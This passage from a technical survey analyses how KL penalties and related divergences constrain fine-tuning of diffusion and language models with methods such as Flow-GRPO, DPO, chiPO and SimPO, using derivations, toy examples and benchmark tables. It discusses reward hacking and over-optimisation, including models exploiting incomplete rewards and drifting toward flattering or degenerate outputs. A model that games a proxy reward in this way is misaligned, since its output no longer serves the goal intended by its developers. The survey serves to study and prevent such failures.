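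½ Δt × (a/2 + 1/a)² × (1 − t)/t × ‖v − v_ref‖²,

where v and v_ref are the predicted velocities and Δt is the step length.

The factor (1 − t)/t is 1/9 at t = 0.9, early in generation, and 9 at t = 0.1, late in generation. If an implementation omits this factor and penalises only the squared difference in velocity, it underweights a change at t = 0.1 by a factor of 81 relative to one at t = 0.9. The sum can then be smaller than the output KL. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, note that developers often set the corresponding weight in preference losses to a constant.

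The noise level also changes the recorded KL. The factor (a/2 + 1/a)² has its minimum, 2, at a = √2, the memoryless schedule. At a = 0.1 it is 101, so the same difference in velocity produces about 50 times as much KL. Path KL values from samplers with different noise levels are therefore not comparable.

When developers train with noise and generate without it, a bound on the noisy sampler's images does not cover the noise-free ones. The two samplers produce the same distribution for the original model, but not necessarily for the fine-tuned one. Changing the velocity by δ changes the direction of movement by (1 + a²/2)δ in Flow-GRPO's sampler, but by δ in the noise-free sampler. The noise-free path KL is also infinite. According to *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), training with any schedule other than the memoryless one ties the model to that schedule.

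In theory, Flow-GRPO's schedule can erase the starting noise, but this requires beginning with infinite noise, which a practical sampler cannot do. For standard normal data, a sampler with very small steps that begins 1% of the way in leaves a correlation of 0.32 between starting noise and output at a = 0.7, compared with 0.01 for the memoryless schedule.

Liu and colleagues also depart from the bound by using 10 denoising steps in training and 40 afterwards. This mismatch seems to have done little harm in their experiments. Accuracy on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, rose from 63% to 95%, and image-quality scores on a separate set of prompts hardly changed.

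### Clipping each step

Besides its penalty towards the reference model, Flow-GRPO uses PPO's clipping to limit the size of each update. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows why the probability ratio is a poor test of that size. If a step's KL(behaviour || policy) is κ, the logarithm of its ratio is normally distributed with mean −κ and standard deviation √(2κ).

With κ = 0.02, for example, 31% of ratios fall outside PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. With κ = 0.5 (a total variation of 0.38), 14% are still inside that range, 61% are below it and 25% are above it, so clipping blocks more updates with negative advantages than with positive ones. Implementations for diffusion models may use much narrower ranges. DPOK allowed a deviation of only 0.0001, and random variation in the ratio reaches that size at a KL of about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

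Flow-DPPO instead applies DPPO's mask to the exact KL of each sampled step, which it computes from the two predicted means. Ping and colleagues report higher rewards and less forgetting than with ratio clipping, and they report that training remained stable when they reused each batch several times.

The trust-region guarantee is also much more informative than it is for text, because the denoising chain is short. For 10 steps and rewards between −1 and 1, the error in the estimated improvement is at most 90 times the largest step KL. If no step's KL exceeds 0.0001, the error is at most 0.009, whereas the same limit per token gave a bound of 1,677 for a response of 4,096 tokens. As with language models, the guarantee depends on the largest KL, which samples cannot establish. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) also points out that clipping has no effect when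 every update uses fresh samples.

### The approximations in Diffusion-DPO

Diffusion-DPO applies DPO to pairs of preferred and rejected images. The stored pairs contain finished images but not the paths that led to them, so the method needs several approximations:

- It replaces the output KL with the path KL, as *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) describes.
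- The intended loss contains an average over unknown paths inside a convex function. Diffusion-DPO moves the average outside, and by Jensen's inequality the result is an upper bound on that loss (*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) gives the derivation).
- To obtain the noisy images along a path, it adds random noise to the finished image. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that this forward process stands in for the model's own denoising paths, which a variant called D3PO samples directly.
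- It estimates the probability of each step from the error in predicting the added noise.

For one preferred and one rejected image at a random step, the loss is

−log sigmoid( −βTω [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)] ),

where T is the number of steps, ω is the step weight and Δ is the policy's squared prediction error minus the reference model's.

Adding noise to finished images gives an approximation, not an upper bound, and it is accurate only if the model's denoising paths resemble the forward process in reverse. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024) defends this approximation on the grounds that the original model has trained to convergence and that a forward KL penalty keeps the policy close to it. The second reason does not apply to Diffusion-DPO, which has no such separate penalty.

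The loss also depends only on a difference between errors. Suppose the reference model's error is 1.00 on both images, and the policy's error is 1.02 on the preferred image and 1.10 on the rejected one. The policy is now worse at denoising both, but the loss has fallen. Zhang and colleagues derive a version of the loss from a KL penalty on single steps. Their version adds a term that favours staying closer to the reference model on rejected images than on preferred ones. This term is also a difference, so it does not limit how far the policy moves from the reference model on both images together.

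### Loose surrogates and wrong rewards

Uehara and colleagues ran one of the few tests with a known true reward. The task was to generate eight-letter DNA sequences that bind strongly to human proteins called transcription factors. They trained a proxy on part of the measurements and scored the generated sequences with both the proxy and the true binding activity.

| | Proxy reward | True reward |
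|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| No penalty, only the last fifth of generation trained | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| Path KL penalty with learned starting noise | 0.989 | 0.88 |

The main fault was in the reward. Without a penalty, the policy produced the same sequence every time, and the proxy overestimated its reward by 0.24. The path KL penalty reduced the overestimate to 0.11 while barely lowering the proxy reward, so even a loose surrogate was useful. The comparison between the last two rows is weaker evidence for learning the starting noise, because the two methods also differ in training algorithm.

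In other cases, the reward leaves something out. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, show Flow-GRPO producing noisy images with blurred backgrounds when the reward measures only whether the text in an image is legible. Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *iADD*, trained models to arrange furniture with a reward for placing a television stand opposite a bed. Objects collided in 54% of the original model's scenes. At the same average reward, they collided in 63% of scenes for DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method without a KL penalty, and 59% for the paper's own method. The DDPO run used no surrogate, so its higher collision rate was not a surrogate's failure. The reward did not account for collisions, and nothing else discouraged them.

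Flow-GRPO describes a failure that can occur even if the reward is correct. When Liu and colleagues trained on a human-preference reward without a KL penalty, image quality held up but the images for a given prompt became nearly alike. As in the account of Korbak and colleagues, maximising even a perfect reward favours the single best image. With a suitable penalty, the policy reached the same reward and preserved quality and diversity, but training took longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to stopping early, in contrast to the language-model results of Gao and colleagues. The two studies used different measures, however, as Gao and colleagues compared true reward at equal KL, while Liu and colleagues used automated quality scores.

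### Whether a strict bound costs only reward

One defence of the path KL is that it is an upper bound, so limiting it may rule out useful changes, but the images cannot drift further than the recorded value. This is correct when the limit is hard, the step weights are exact, and the sampler is the same in training and use.

The defence is weaker for a penalty. In the example with dogs and cats, cats were almost three times as common under the biased optimum as under the intended one. Developers also choose β by looking at results, so if harmless differences between paths take up 50 nats, developers may weaken the penalty until the policy can use 50 nats. Another policy could use all 50 to change the images themselves.

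He and colleagues object to the cost itself. The reference model is usually imperfect, so a penalty on every image slows learning and discourages good images that the reference model rarely produces. They argue that only images with misleading rewards need a penalty. Their method compares each image with the others in its batch and computes

(share of images it beats on the trained reward) − (average share it beats on two other reward models).

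If an image beats 95% of the batch on the legible-text model but only 30% on the other two models, the difference is 0.65. The method penalises the images with the largest differences. He and colleagues report that penalising about 10% of the images was enough to prevent reward hacking.

This is a reasonable way to find errors that the reward models do not share, but it does not penalize an image that all three overrate. The penalty no longer bounds the output KL, because it ignores most images. The method also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, which weakens the limit on the total distance from the original model.

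### Other ways to stay close to the original model

Another option is to apply the penalty to a fixed set of images from the original model. Fan and colleagues tried this in supervised fine-tuning, where the penalty approximates the forward KL. Adding a constant to every image's reward, so that the model learns to imitate all of them to some extent, improved visual quality only slightly. Penalising differences between the fine-tuned and original models' denoising predictions on the same images worked better but lowered the reward. They attribute the difference from DPOK to the fixed images, since DPOK applies its penalty to new images from the policy at every update.

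Neupane and colleagues instead restrict which steps receive updates. Their method begins with 5 of the 20 denoising steps and adds 5 more at each stage, while discarding unpromising paths and branching from good ones. Training on any five steps gave more varied images than training on all 20 at a similar reward. They also measured how strongly the model compresses volumes of starting noise as it turns them into images. Compression was 1,605 nats lower with sparse updates (standard error 437).

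This measures lost variety rather than distance from the reference model, so a policy could shift every image by the same amount and still preserve volume perfectly. The network also shares its parameters across steps, so an update at five steps can change the others. In the DNA experiment, training only the last fifth of generation barely improved the true reward, though Neupane and colleagues would expect that because their theory favours including early steps.

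Rejection sampling controls the output KL directly, without needing the probability of any path. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) starts from a standard result. If we generate images with the reference model and accept each one with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, the accepted images follow the intended optimum exactly. At β = 0.1, however, an image whose reward is 0.5 below the maximum is accepted only 0.7% of the time.

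Keeping a fixed share of the highest-scoring images takes less computation and is still exactly optimal for a transformed reward that increases with the original. The best-of-n formula bounds the output KL at log 2 − ½, or 0.19 nats, when the better of two images is kept. Anil and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the accepted samples. Their main version trains only the earlier denoising steps and uses the reference model for the rest. With Stable Diffusion 2, it improved a score for how well images match their prompts by 8.8% over the original model and outperformed policy-gradient methods. The KL guarantee covers the accepted images and applies to the fine-tuned model only to the extent that training reproduces their distribution.

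## DPO: a constraint that sees only the training pairs

Most of the methods covered so far sample from the policy during training, so they can measure divergence on its current outputs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead trains a language model on a stored set of comparisons, without sampling from the policy or using a separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the same KL-penalised reward as RLHF, but the resulting loss depends only on the responses in the stored pairs.

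### From the KL penalty to a loss on pairs

The derivation, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, takes three steps:

1. The closed-form optimum under the KL penalty, solved for the reward, gives r(y) = β log[optimum(y)/reference(y)] + β log Z.
2. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of human comparisons, sets the probability that people prefer one response to another at sigmoid(difference in reward). Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so the subtraction removes it. This matters because Z is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute.
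3. DPO replaces the unknown optimum with the policy in training and looks for the policy that makes the recorded preferences most probable.

For each pair, the loss is

−log sigmoid( β log[policy(chosen)/reference(chosen)] − β log[policy(rejected)/reference(rejected)] ).

The quantity β log[policy(y)/reference(y)] is the policy's implied reward for response y. Every policy is the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective for its own implied reward, but it is the optimum for the true reward only if its implied reward is correct on every possible response, up to a constant for each prompt. Song and colleagues call this requirement unrealistic, because supervised learning can at best make the implied reward accurate on average over responses like those in the data. The guarantee therefore fails at the third step.

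Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the stored comparison prefers A to B. C is not in the data.

| | Reference | Nearby policy | Distant policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 0.495 | 0.90 | 0.0495 |
| B (rejected) | 0.495 | 0.09 | 0.00495 |
| C (unseen) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9456 |
| DPO loss at β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 0.38 | 4.2 |
| Implied reward of C minus that of A | 0 | −0.06 | 0.69 |

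Both policies make A ten times as likely as B, so they have the same loss at any β. The distant policy gives C almost every time, which implies that C is much better than A. Further comparisons between A and B cannot distinguish the two policies.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss can also be derived from a much weaker penalty, in which the KL sum covers only the responses in the training data. Suppose C is as good as A, and both are better than B by enough to make A ten times as likely as B. The optimal policy gives C 1.8% of the time under the full KL penalty, but 80% of the time if the penalty covers only A and B. Minimising the DPO loss is consistent with either objective, so which one the trained policy follows depends on the network and the optimiser.

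### Coverage and an online correction

Song and colleagues analyse this gap through coverage, the largest ratio policy(y)/reference(y) over all responses y. They prove that if a constant C bounds this ratio for every possible policy, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implied reward. But a policy that always gives the same response y has a ratio of 1/reference(y), so C is at least the number of possible responses, which is enormous even for short texts.

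Without such a bound, DPO can return a policy with infinite reverse KL, even if its implied reward is almost perfect on the reference model's responses. In the proof, the reference model assigns probability to only two of three responses. If β is 0.1 and the implied reward is 0.01 too low on both, their probabilities are exp(−0.1), or 0.905, times the correct values, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response. A real language model assigns every response some probability, so the KL would be finite. If the third response had a reference probability of one in ten billion, it would add about 2 nats.

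RLHF avoids an infinite reverse KL because it computes its penalty on the policy's own samples. The reverse KL of its optimal policy is bounded whenever rewards have a fixed range. Song and colleagues point out that developers can enforce such a range by clipping the reward model's scores, but DPO has no comparable control over the implied rewards of responses outside its training pairs.

Their algorithm, HyPO, adds the missing reverse KL penalty to DPO. At each update, it samples responses from the current policy, without labelling them, and uses them to estimate the penalty's gradient, which is correct on average. The results below come from Pythia models that write summaries of up to 53 tokens, judged by GPT-4.

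| | Win rate | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The two methods differ only in the added term, so the comparison isolates its effect. DPO's distance of 69 nats from the reference model amounts to at least 1.3 nats per token, even though its derivation supposedly includes a KL penalty. HyPO reduces the distance by 29% to 40%, but the distance remains large, and HyPO's win rates remain below those of PPO. In a separate experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 26.0% to 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. DPO lowered the model's score on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

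### When both responses become less likely

Many researchers have observed DPO lowering the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one, an effect called likelihood displacement. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of a preference dataset for 100 epochs. The log-probabilities of both responses fell, and that of the rejected response fell faster.

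The loss permits this because it approaches its minimum as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever the chosen response's probability. The gradient with respect to the rejected probability contains a factor of 1/policy(rejected), so it grows as that probability shrinks. Because all probabilities sum to 1, any probability the two stored responses together lose must go to other responses.

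Song and colleagues reply that a fall in the chosen response's probability can be desirable, because the best response may not be in the data. Suppose three responses contain zero, one and two useful details and are equally likely at first. In the training data, the response with one detail is chosen over the response with none, and the policy learns that each extra detail makes a response ten times as likely. The probabilities become 0.9%, 9% and 90%. The chosen response has fallen from 33% to 9%, but the policy has correctly learned to give the response with two details, which is the best one.

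They simulated this with 100 responses described by 16 shared features, using comparisons among only 50 of the responses. DPO and online reinforcement learning both lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses and raised the log-probability of the best unseen response. When they replaced the shared features with a separate parameter for each response, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, but the comparisons provided no information about which of these were good.

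Whether displacement is harmful therefore depends on which responses gain probability, and the training loss does not measure that. If the extra "details" in the example were flattering remarks, and readers liked one but disliked two, the policy would change in the same way and have the same loss.

### More training and worse responses

In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* established that over-optimisation also affects DPO and similar methods, even though these methods have no separate reward model to exploit. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, which measured win rates against the starting model over successive epochs. DPO's win rate rose at first and then dropped substantially for every model they tried. Stopping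 at the lowest validation loss did not select the best checkpoint, because that loss also measures only stored pairs.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. The trained model's win rate against the starting model was 51.8% after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. The chosen responses also became steadily less likely. Of those whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6% fell again in each of the next three. In this run, much of the displaced probability seems to have gone to worse summaries.

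### Limits on the margin and on the chosen response

One cause of drift is that the DPO loss always falls as the margin between the two log-ratios grows. If every comparison favours A over B, the minimum is at an infinite margin for any β. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2024, sets a target instead. Its loss is

(log[policy(chosen)/reference(chosen)] − log[policy(rejected)/reference(rejected)] − 1/(2τ))²,

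where a larger τ means a smaller target. At τ = 0.217 the target is log 10, and both the nearby and the distant policy in the three-response example have a loss of exactly zero. IPO prevents an unlimited margin on the stored pair, but it does not limit the probability of C. Song and colleagues prove that its reverse KL can be infinite too.

Another repair adds a supervised loss that raises the probability of chosen responses. Cho and colleagues calculate that at common settings (β = 0.1 and a weight of 1), this term pushes up the probability of the chosen response at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. In their small experiment, it drove that probability towards 100% and moved the model far from the reference.

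Their own method, BDPO, changes the rejected term. It replaces policy(rejected) with the mixture

λ policy(rejected) + (1 − λ) reference(rejected),

which cannot fall below (1 − λ) reference(rejected). Once the policy has nearly stopped giving the rejected response, the loss can fall further only if the chosen response becomes more likely. This also sets a floor. If the loss never rises during training, and each prompt has one pair, the chosen response keeps at least 1 − λ of its reference probability. With λ = 0.5, A cannot fall below 0.2475, which rules out the distant policy.

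But the floor does not keep the policy close to the reference. A policy that gives A 25% of the time, C 75% of the time and never gives B has a slightly lower BDPO loss than the reference model, even though its reverse KL is 3.1 nats. Any model also gives a long stored response a tiny probability, so a floor on that probability directly protects almost none of what the policy writes. The evidence for BDPO is mainly practical. On an instruction-following benchmark, BDPO scored 27.2 with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 25.3 for DPO, and 74.3 compared with 72.7 with a 7-billion-parameter model. Each result comes from a single run. In the small experiment that tracked KL, BDPO stayed close to the reference model while DPO moved far away.

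### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the underlying KL penalty is also too weak. Their method, χPO, uses a loss derived from KL plus half the chi-squared divergence. It changes one line of DPO code, replacing each log z in the loss with z + log z, where z is policy(y)/reference(y). It also clips the resulting margin.

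The extra z penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000 under KL, but only by up to roughly 11 under the combined penalty.

An example of theirs shows the effect when the data say nothing about a rare response. The reference model gives a safe response half the time, two rare responses 0.5% each, and a poor response 49%. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, one rare response has 1, and the other two have 0. Neither rare response appears in the data, and the learned reward confuses them. At β = 0.1, the optimal policies for this learned reward are:

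| | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe response | 50% | 40% | 93% |
| Overrated rare response | 0.5% | 60% | 3% |
| Other two responses | 49.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Average true reward | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

DPO lowers the probability of both responses in the data, which is the harmful form of likelihood displacement. A larger β helps a great deal. DPO reaches 0.42 at its best β of about 0.22, but χPO still does better. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's advantage grows as the rare responses become rarer and the dataset becomes larger.

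Their main theorem compares χPO's policy with any alternative policy. With a suitable β, the shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to

√( (1 + χ²(alternative || reference)) / n ),

where n is the number of comparisons. χPO is therefore competitive with any policy that the data cover well, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy. In the best case for χPO, the developer knows the alternative's divergence in advance and sets β accordingly. With a general-purpose β, the shortfall is proportional to (1 + χ²)/√n.

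The proof relies on an assumption as well as the new loss. On the pair A and B, χPO favours the nearby policy, whose loss is 0.52, compared with 0.58 for the distant one. But a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.025, 0.0005 and 0.975 has nearly the same loss as the nearby policy, even though it is 4.4 nats from the reference. The theorem excludes this policy by assuming that implied rewards stay within a fixed range on all responses. The policy's implied reward for C would exceed that for A by more than 10, which is impossible if true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Clipping the margin in the loss affects only stored pairs, so a real language model could violate this assumption and the loss would not show it.

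In Pipano and colleagues' summarisation experiment, χPO's win rate was 51.2% after one epoch, 48.9% after two and 48.3% after four. It was far more stable than DPO's, but the later checkpoints were slightly worse than the untrained model. The chi-squared term reduced over-optimisation in this experiment but did not eliminate it.

### Divergences that resist displacement

Pipano and colleagues ask which divergences can prevent displacement. They write a divergence as the average of f(z) over the reference model's responses, where z is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. Setting f(z) = z log z gives reverse KL. They then return to the weaker objective that penalises only training responses. Suppose some unseen response has at least as high a reward as the training responses. The policy can give that response more probability without penalty, so at the optimum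 each training response has a z no higher than the value that minimises f.

For KL, the minimum of f is at 1/e, so every training response, including the chosen one, falls to at most 37% of its reference probability. For χPO's divergence, the limit is 57%. A divergence can avoid this forced decline only if the minimum of f is at 1 or above. Pipano and colleagues call such divergences displacement-resistant and prove that, contrary to the assumption in earlier work, f need not be convex.

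SquaredPO uses f(z) = ½(log z)², which has its minimum at exactly z = 1. It replaces log z in the DPO loss with (log z)/z, which is equivalent to dividing β by z. If the chosen response becomes half as likely, its effective β doubles.

SquaredPO's win rate in the summarisation experiment stayed between 50.6% and 51.0% over four epochs. Chosen responses still became less likely, but the drop was smaller than with DPO, and only 4.2% of the responses whose likelihood fell in the first epoch became less likely in every later one. None of the methods improved much on the starting model. After one epoch, DPO was slightly ahead on both the summaries and AlpacaEval, though the training settings were standard choices for DPO.

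The condition on f is necessary but not sufficient, as Pipano and colleagues acknowledge and the three-response example shows. In that example, (log z)/z is higher for A than for B by 9.7 under the nearby policy and by 437 under the distant one, so SquaredPO's loss is lower for the distant policy, which gives C 95% of the time. SquaredPO's stability probably comes from how quickly its loss flattens. At β = 0.1, with A unchanged, B must fall to 10% of its reference probability for DPO's loss to reach 0.58, but only to 40% for SquaredPO's. This weakens the pressure to move the probabilities further, but a policy that did drift would not incur a higher loss.

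### Noisy labels and data from other models

A small divergence does not prevent reward hacking if a few mistaken labels determine how the policy changes. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove this in *Sail into the Headwind* for a model with three responses and tightly limited parameters, in which no two policies are more than 0.46 nats apart. The data cover the best response well but include a poor response only once. If the true rewards differ by 1, the Bradley–Terry model implies that people prefer the poor response 27% of the time. When that happens, DPO and IPO raise its probability because of that one label. With a probability of at least 10%, average reward ends more than 0.15 below the best available, whatever β or τ is. The same holds for χPO when β is at most 1/3, and for SimPO, which has no reference model.

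A second construction reverses the error. The starting model is already the best available, but its best response appears rarely in the data and loses a comparison by chance. All of these methods, and DPO with a supervised term, can then make the model worse. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore change the labels during training so that comparisons involving rarely seen responses have less influence. Combined with a reward objective that allows for errors in poorly covered responses, this improved on DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2.0.

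These results do not contradict χPO's theorem, which assumes that the reference model generated the stored responses. Developers often use responses from other models instead. The UltraFeedback dataset, for example, includes responses from GPT-4, and developers who train smaller models on the dataset do not have GPT-4's probabilities for those responses.

Barla and colleagues designed PEPO for this situation. It divides the comparisons into separate subsets, trains a DPO-style policy on each, and bases a response's final probability on the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. A response to which only one policy assigns a high probability, perhaps because of a mislabelled pair, therefore remains unlikely. The table shows the best win rates against the starting model after training on UltraFeedback.

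| | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1% | 87.2% |
| χPO | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 69.7% | 72.4% |

With enough subsets, PEPO's win rate levelled off during training, while DPO's fell. Its guarantee does not require knowing which model wrote the data, but the error bound grows with the number of possible responses, so it is uninformative for language models. PEPO must also run every policy in the group to generate text, and because its output combines those policies, it does not produce a single model that developers could train further.

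## Preference losses without a reference model

DPO's loss compares the policy with the reference model, but only on stored pairs. Three well-known preference losses leave the reference model out: contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO).

One reason to drop the reference model is to save time and memory. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports about 20% less run time and 10% less memory than with an ordinary DPO implementation. Another reason is that a model generates text from its own probabilities, while DPO's implied reward depends on the ratio of those probabilities to the reference model's. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implied reward ranked correctly, the rejected response still had a higher average log-probability per token than the preferred one.

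### The three losses

With |y| for the number of tokens in response y, the losses for one pair are:

- CPO: −log sigmoid( β log policy(chosen) − β log policy(rejected) ) − λ log policy(chosen)
- ORPO: −log p(chosen) − λ log sigmoid( log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected) )
- SimPO: −log sigmoid( (β/|chosen|) log policy(chosen) − (β/|rejected|) log policy(rejected) − γ )

In ORPO, p(y) is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, and odds(y) is p(y) / (1 − p(y)).

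*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) introduced CPO for machine translation. The last term of CPO is a supervised loss that raises the probability of the chosen response. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) combine supervised fine-tuning and preference learning in a single stage in *ORPO*. They had found that fine-tuning on chosen responses alone also made the rejected ones more likely, so they added the odds term to separate the two. SimPO has no supervised term. It divides each log-probability by the response's length and requires the chosen response to win by a fixed margin γ.

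The training settings also limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. Meng and colleagues made one pass over the data, at learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. Xu and colleagues also made one pass, and trained only 12 million parameters added to a 13-billion-parameter model. Hong and colleagues, however, trained for up to ten passes at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶. ORPO usually starts from a model without instruction training, so there is less reason to stay close to that model.

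### Why none of these limits the distance

None of the three formulas includes the starting model's probabilities, so a policy has the same loss wherever its training began. Suppose a policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The reverse KL is zero if the starting model gave the same probabilities and 4.2 nats if it gave 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, but all three losses are the same in both cases.

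Length normalisation only changes how the stored responses compare with each other. If A and B in the earlier three-response example have the same length, the nearby and distant policies have the same SimPO loss, just as they have the same DPO loss.

SimPO's margin γ is a minimum target, and the loss continues to fall beyond it. With β = 2 and γ = 1, which Meng and colleagues used for one Llama 3 model, the slope of the loss is half its maximum when the chosen response's average log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by 0.5 nats per token. At that gap, if both responses are 200 tokens long, the chosen one is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the rejected one. IPO's squared loss instead rises again once the gap passes its target.

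A supervised term rules out the distant policy in the three-response example, because it rises from 0.11 to 3.0 when the probability of A falls from 0.90 to 0.0495. But it pulls the policy towards the chosen responses, whatever probabilities the starting model gave them. If the starting model gave the chosen response once in 10,000 times, the term is lowest when the policy always gives it, which puts the policy at a reverse KL of 9.2 nats from the starting model. Xu and colleagues derive the term from a limit on KL(preferred data || policy). This KL would approximate a forward KL from the starting model if the starting model had written the preferred responses, but GPT-4 and human translators wrote many of them.

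The preference term can also outweigh the supervised one. When Hong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with λ = 0.1, the chosen responses became more likely. With λ = 1, the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely while the gap between them grew. The λ = 1 model did worse on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better on open-ended tasks such as roleplay.

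A small learning rate and few passes over the data limit how far the parameters can move. Adam, the usual optimiser, changes each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so 500 steps at 10⁻⁶ can move a parameter by about 0.0005. This limits every kind of change, including harmful ones, but the effect on the policy's outputs depends on the model and how billions of small movements combine.

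### SimPO as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

SimPO's core follows from an objective that rewards randomness instead of closeness to a reference. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that preference optimisation without a reference is equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, extended the result to SimPO. The objective is

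average reward + α H(policy), where H(policy) = −Σ policy(y) log policy(y).

H is the entropy, which is highest when all responses are equally likely. The derivation has the same three steps as DPO's:

1. The optimal policy is exp(r(y)/α) / Z, so the reward is r(y) = α log optimum(y) + α log Z.
2. As in DPO, log Z cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses.
3. Replacing the optimum with the policy in training gives the loss −log sigmoid( α log policy(chosen) − α log policy(rejected) ).

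This is also CPO's preference term. If there are N possible responses, KL(policy || uniform) = log N − H(policy), so the entropy bonus is a KL penalty towards a reference that makes every response equally likely.

A uniform reference describes good text poorly. In the earlier example, the reference model answers directly 60% of the time, asks for more detail 39% of the time and flatters 1% of the time. If all three responses have the same reward, the ordinary KL penalty leaves the policy unchanged. The entropy bonus makes the three responses equally likely, so flattery rises from 1% to 33%. The policy's reverse KL from the reference model is then 0.92 nats.

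GPT-2's vocabulary allows about e²⁶⁰ strings of 24 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. At the optimum, a single string would need a reward about 260α higher than the others' to be as likely as all of them combined. Models trained with SimPO still write fluently, probably because they start as good language models and training stops long before they get near this optimum.

The derivation supplies neither the length normalisation nor the margin, which Çağatan and Akgün call "post-hoc empirical modifications". Length normalisation also breaks the second step, because replacing α with β/|y| gives the log Z terms different weights for responses of different lengths, so they no longer cancel.

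These two additions account for much of SimPO's success. Meng and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without a margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |

Without length normalisation, the models wrote long, repetitive text and did worse than DPO. This agrees with a controlled comparison by Liu and colleagues, who removed the reference from DPO without replacing it. The modified method did not outperform DPO with a well-chosen β.

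### Distance and ability after SimPO training

Meng and colleagues report that SimPO's KL from the starting model was "reasonably small". They attribute this to the small learning rate, a varied dataset and language models' tendency to retain prior knowledge. But they measured it on the chosen responses of a held-out set, not on text sampled from the policy.

A measurement on chosen responses can miss a large change. In the earlier example of two models that differ only after "No", the KL over whole responses is 1.5 nats, but the measurement is zero if every chosen response begins with "Yes". Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with proper tuning, but they warn that without explicit regularisation a model could reach a low loss and still degenerate.

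On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 percentage points in the four main settings, while ORPO and CPO did worse than DPO in all of them. The methods rank differently on mathematics. The table shows their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.1% | 40.5% | 46.3% | 68.7% |
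| DPO | 21.8% | 40.3% | 38.7% | 49.8% |
| SimPO | 22.2% | 35.3% | 31.5% | 50.7% |
| ORPO | 42.2% | 36.9% | 50.0% | 64.6% |
| CPO | 33.1% | 38.7% | 46.9% | 67.4% |

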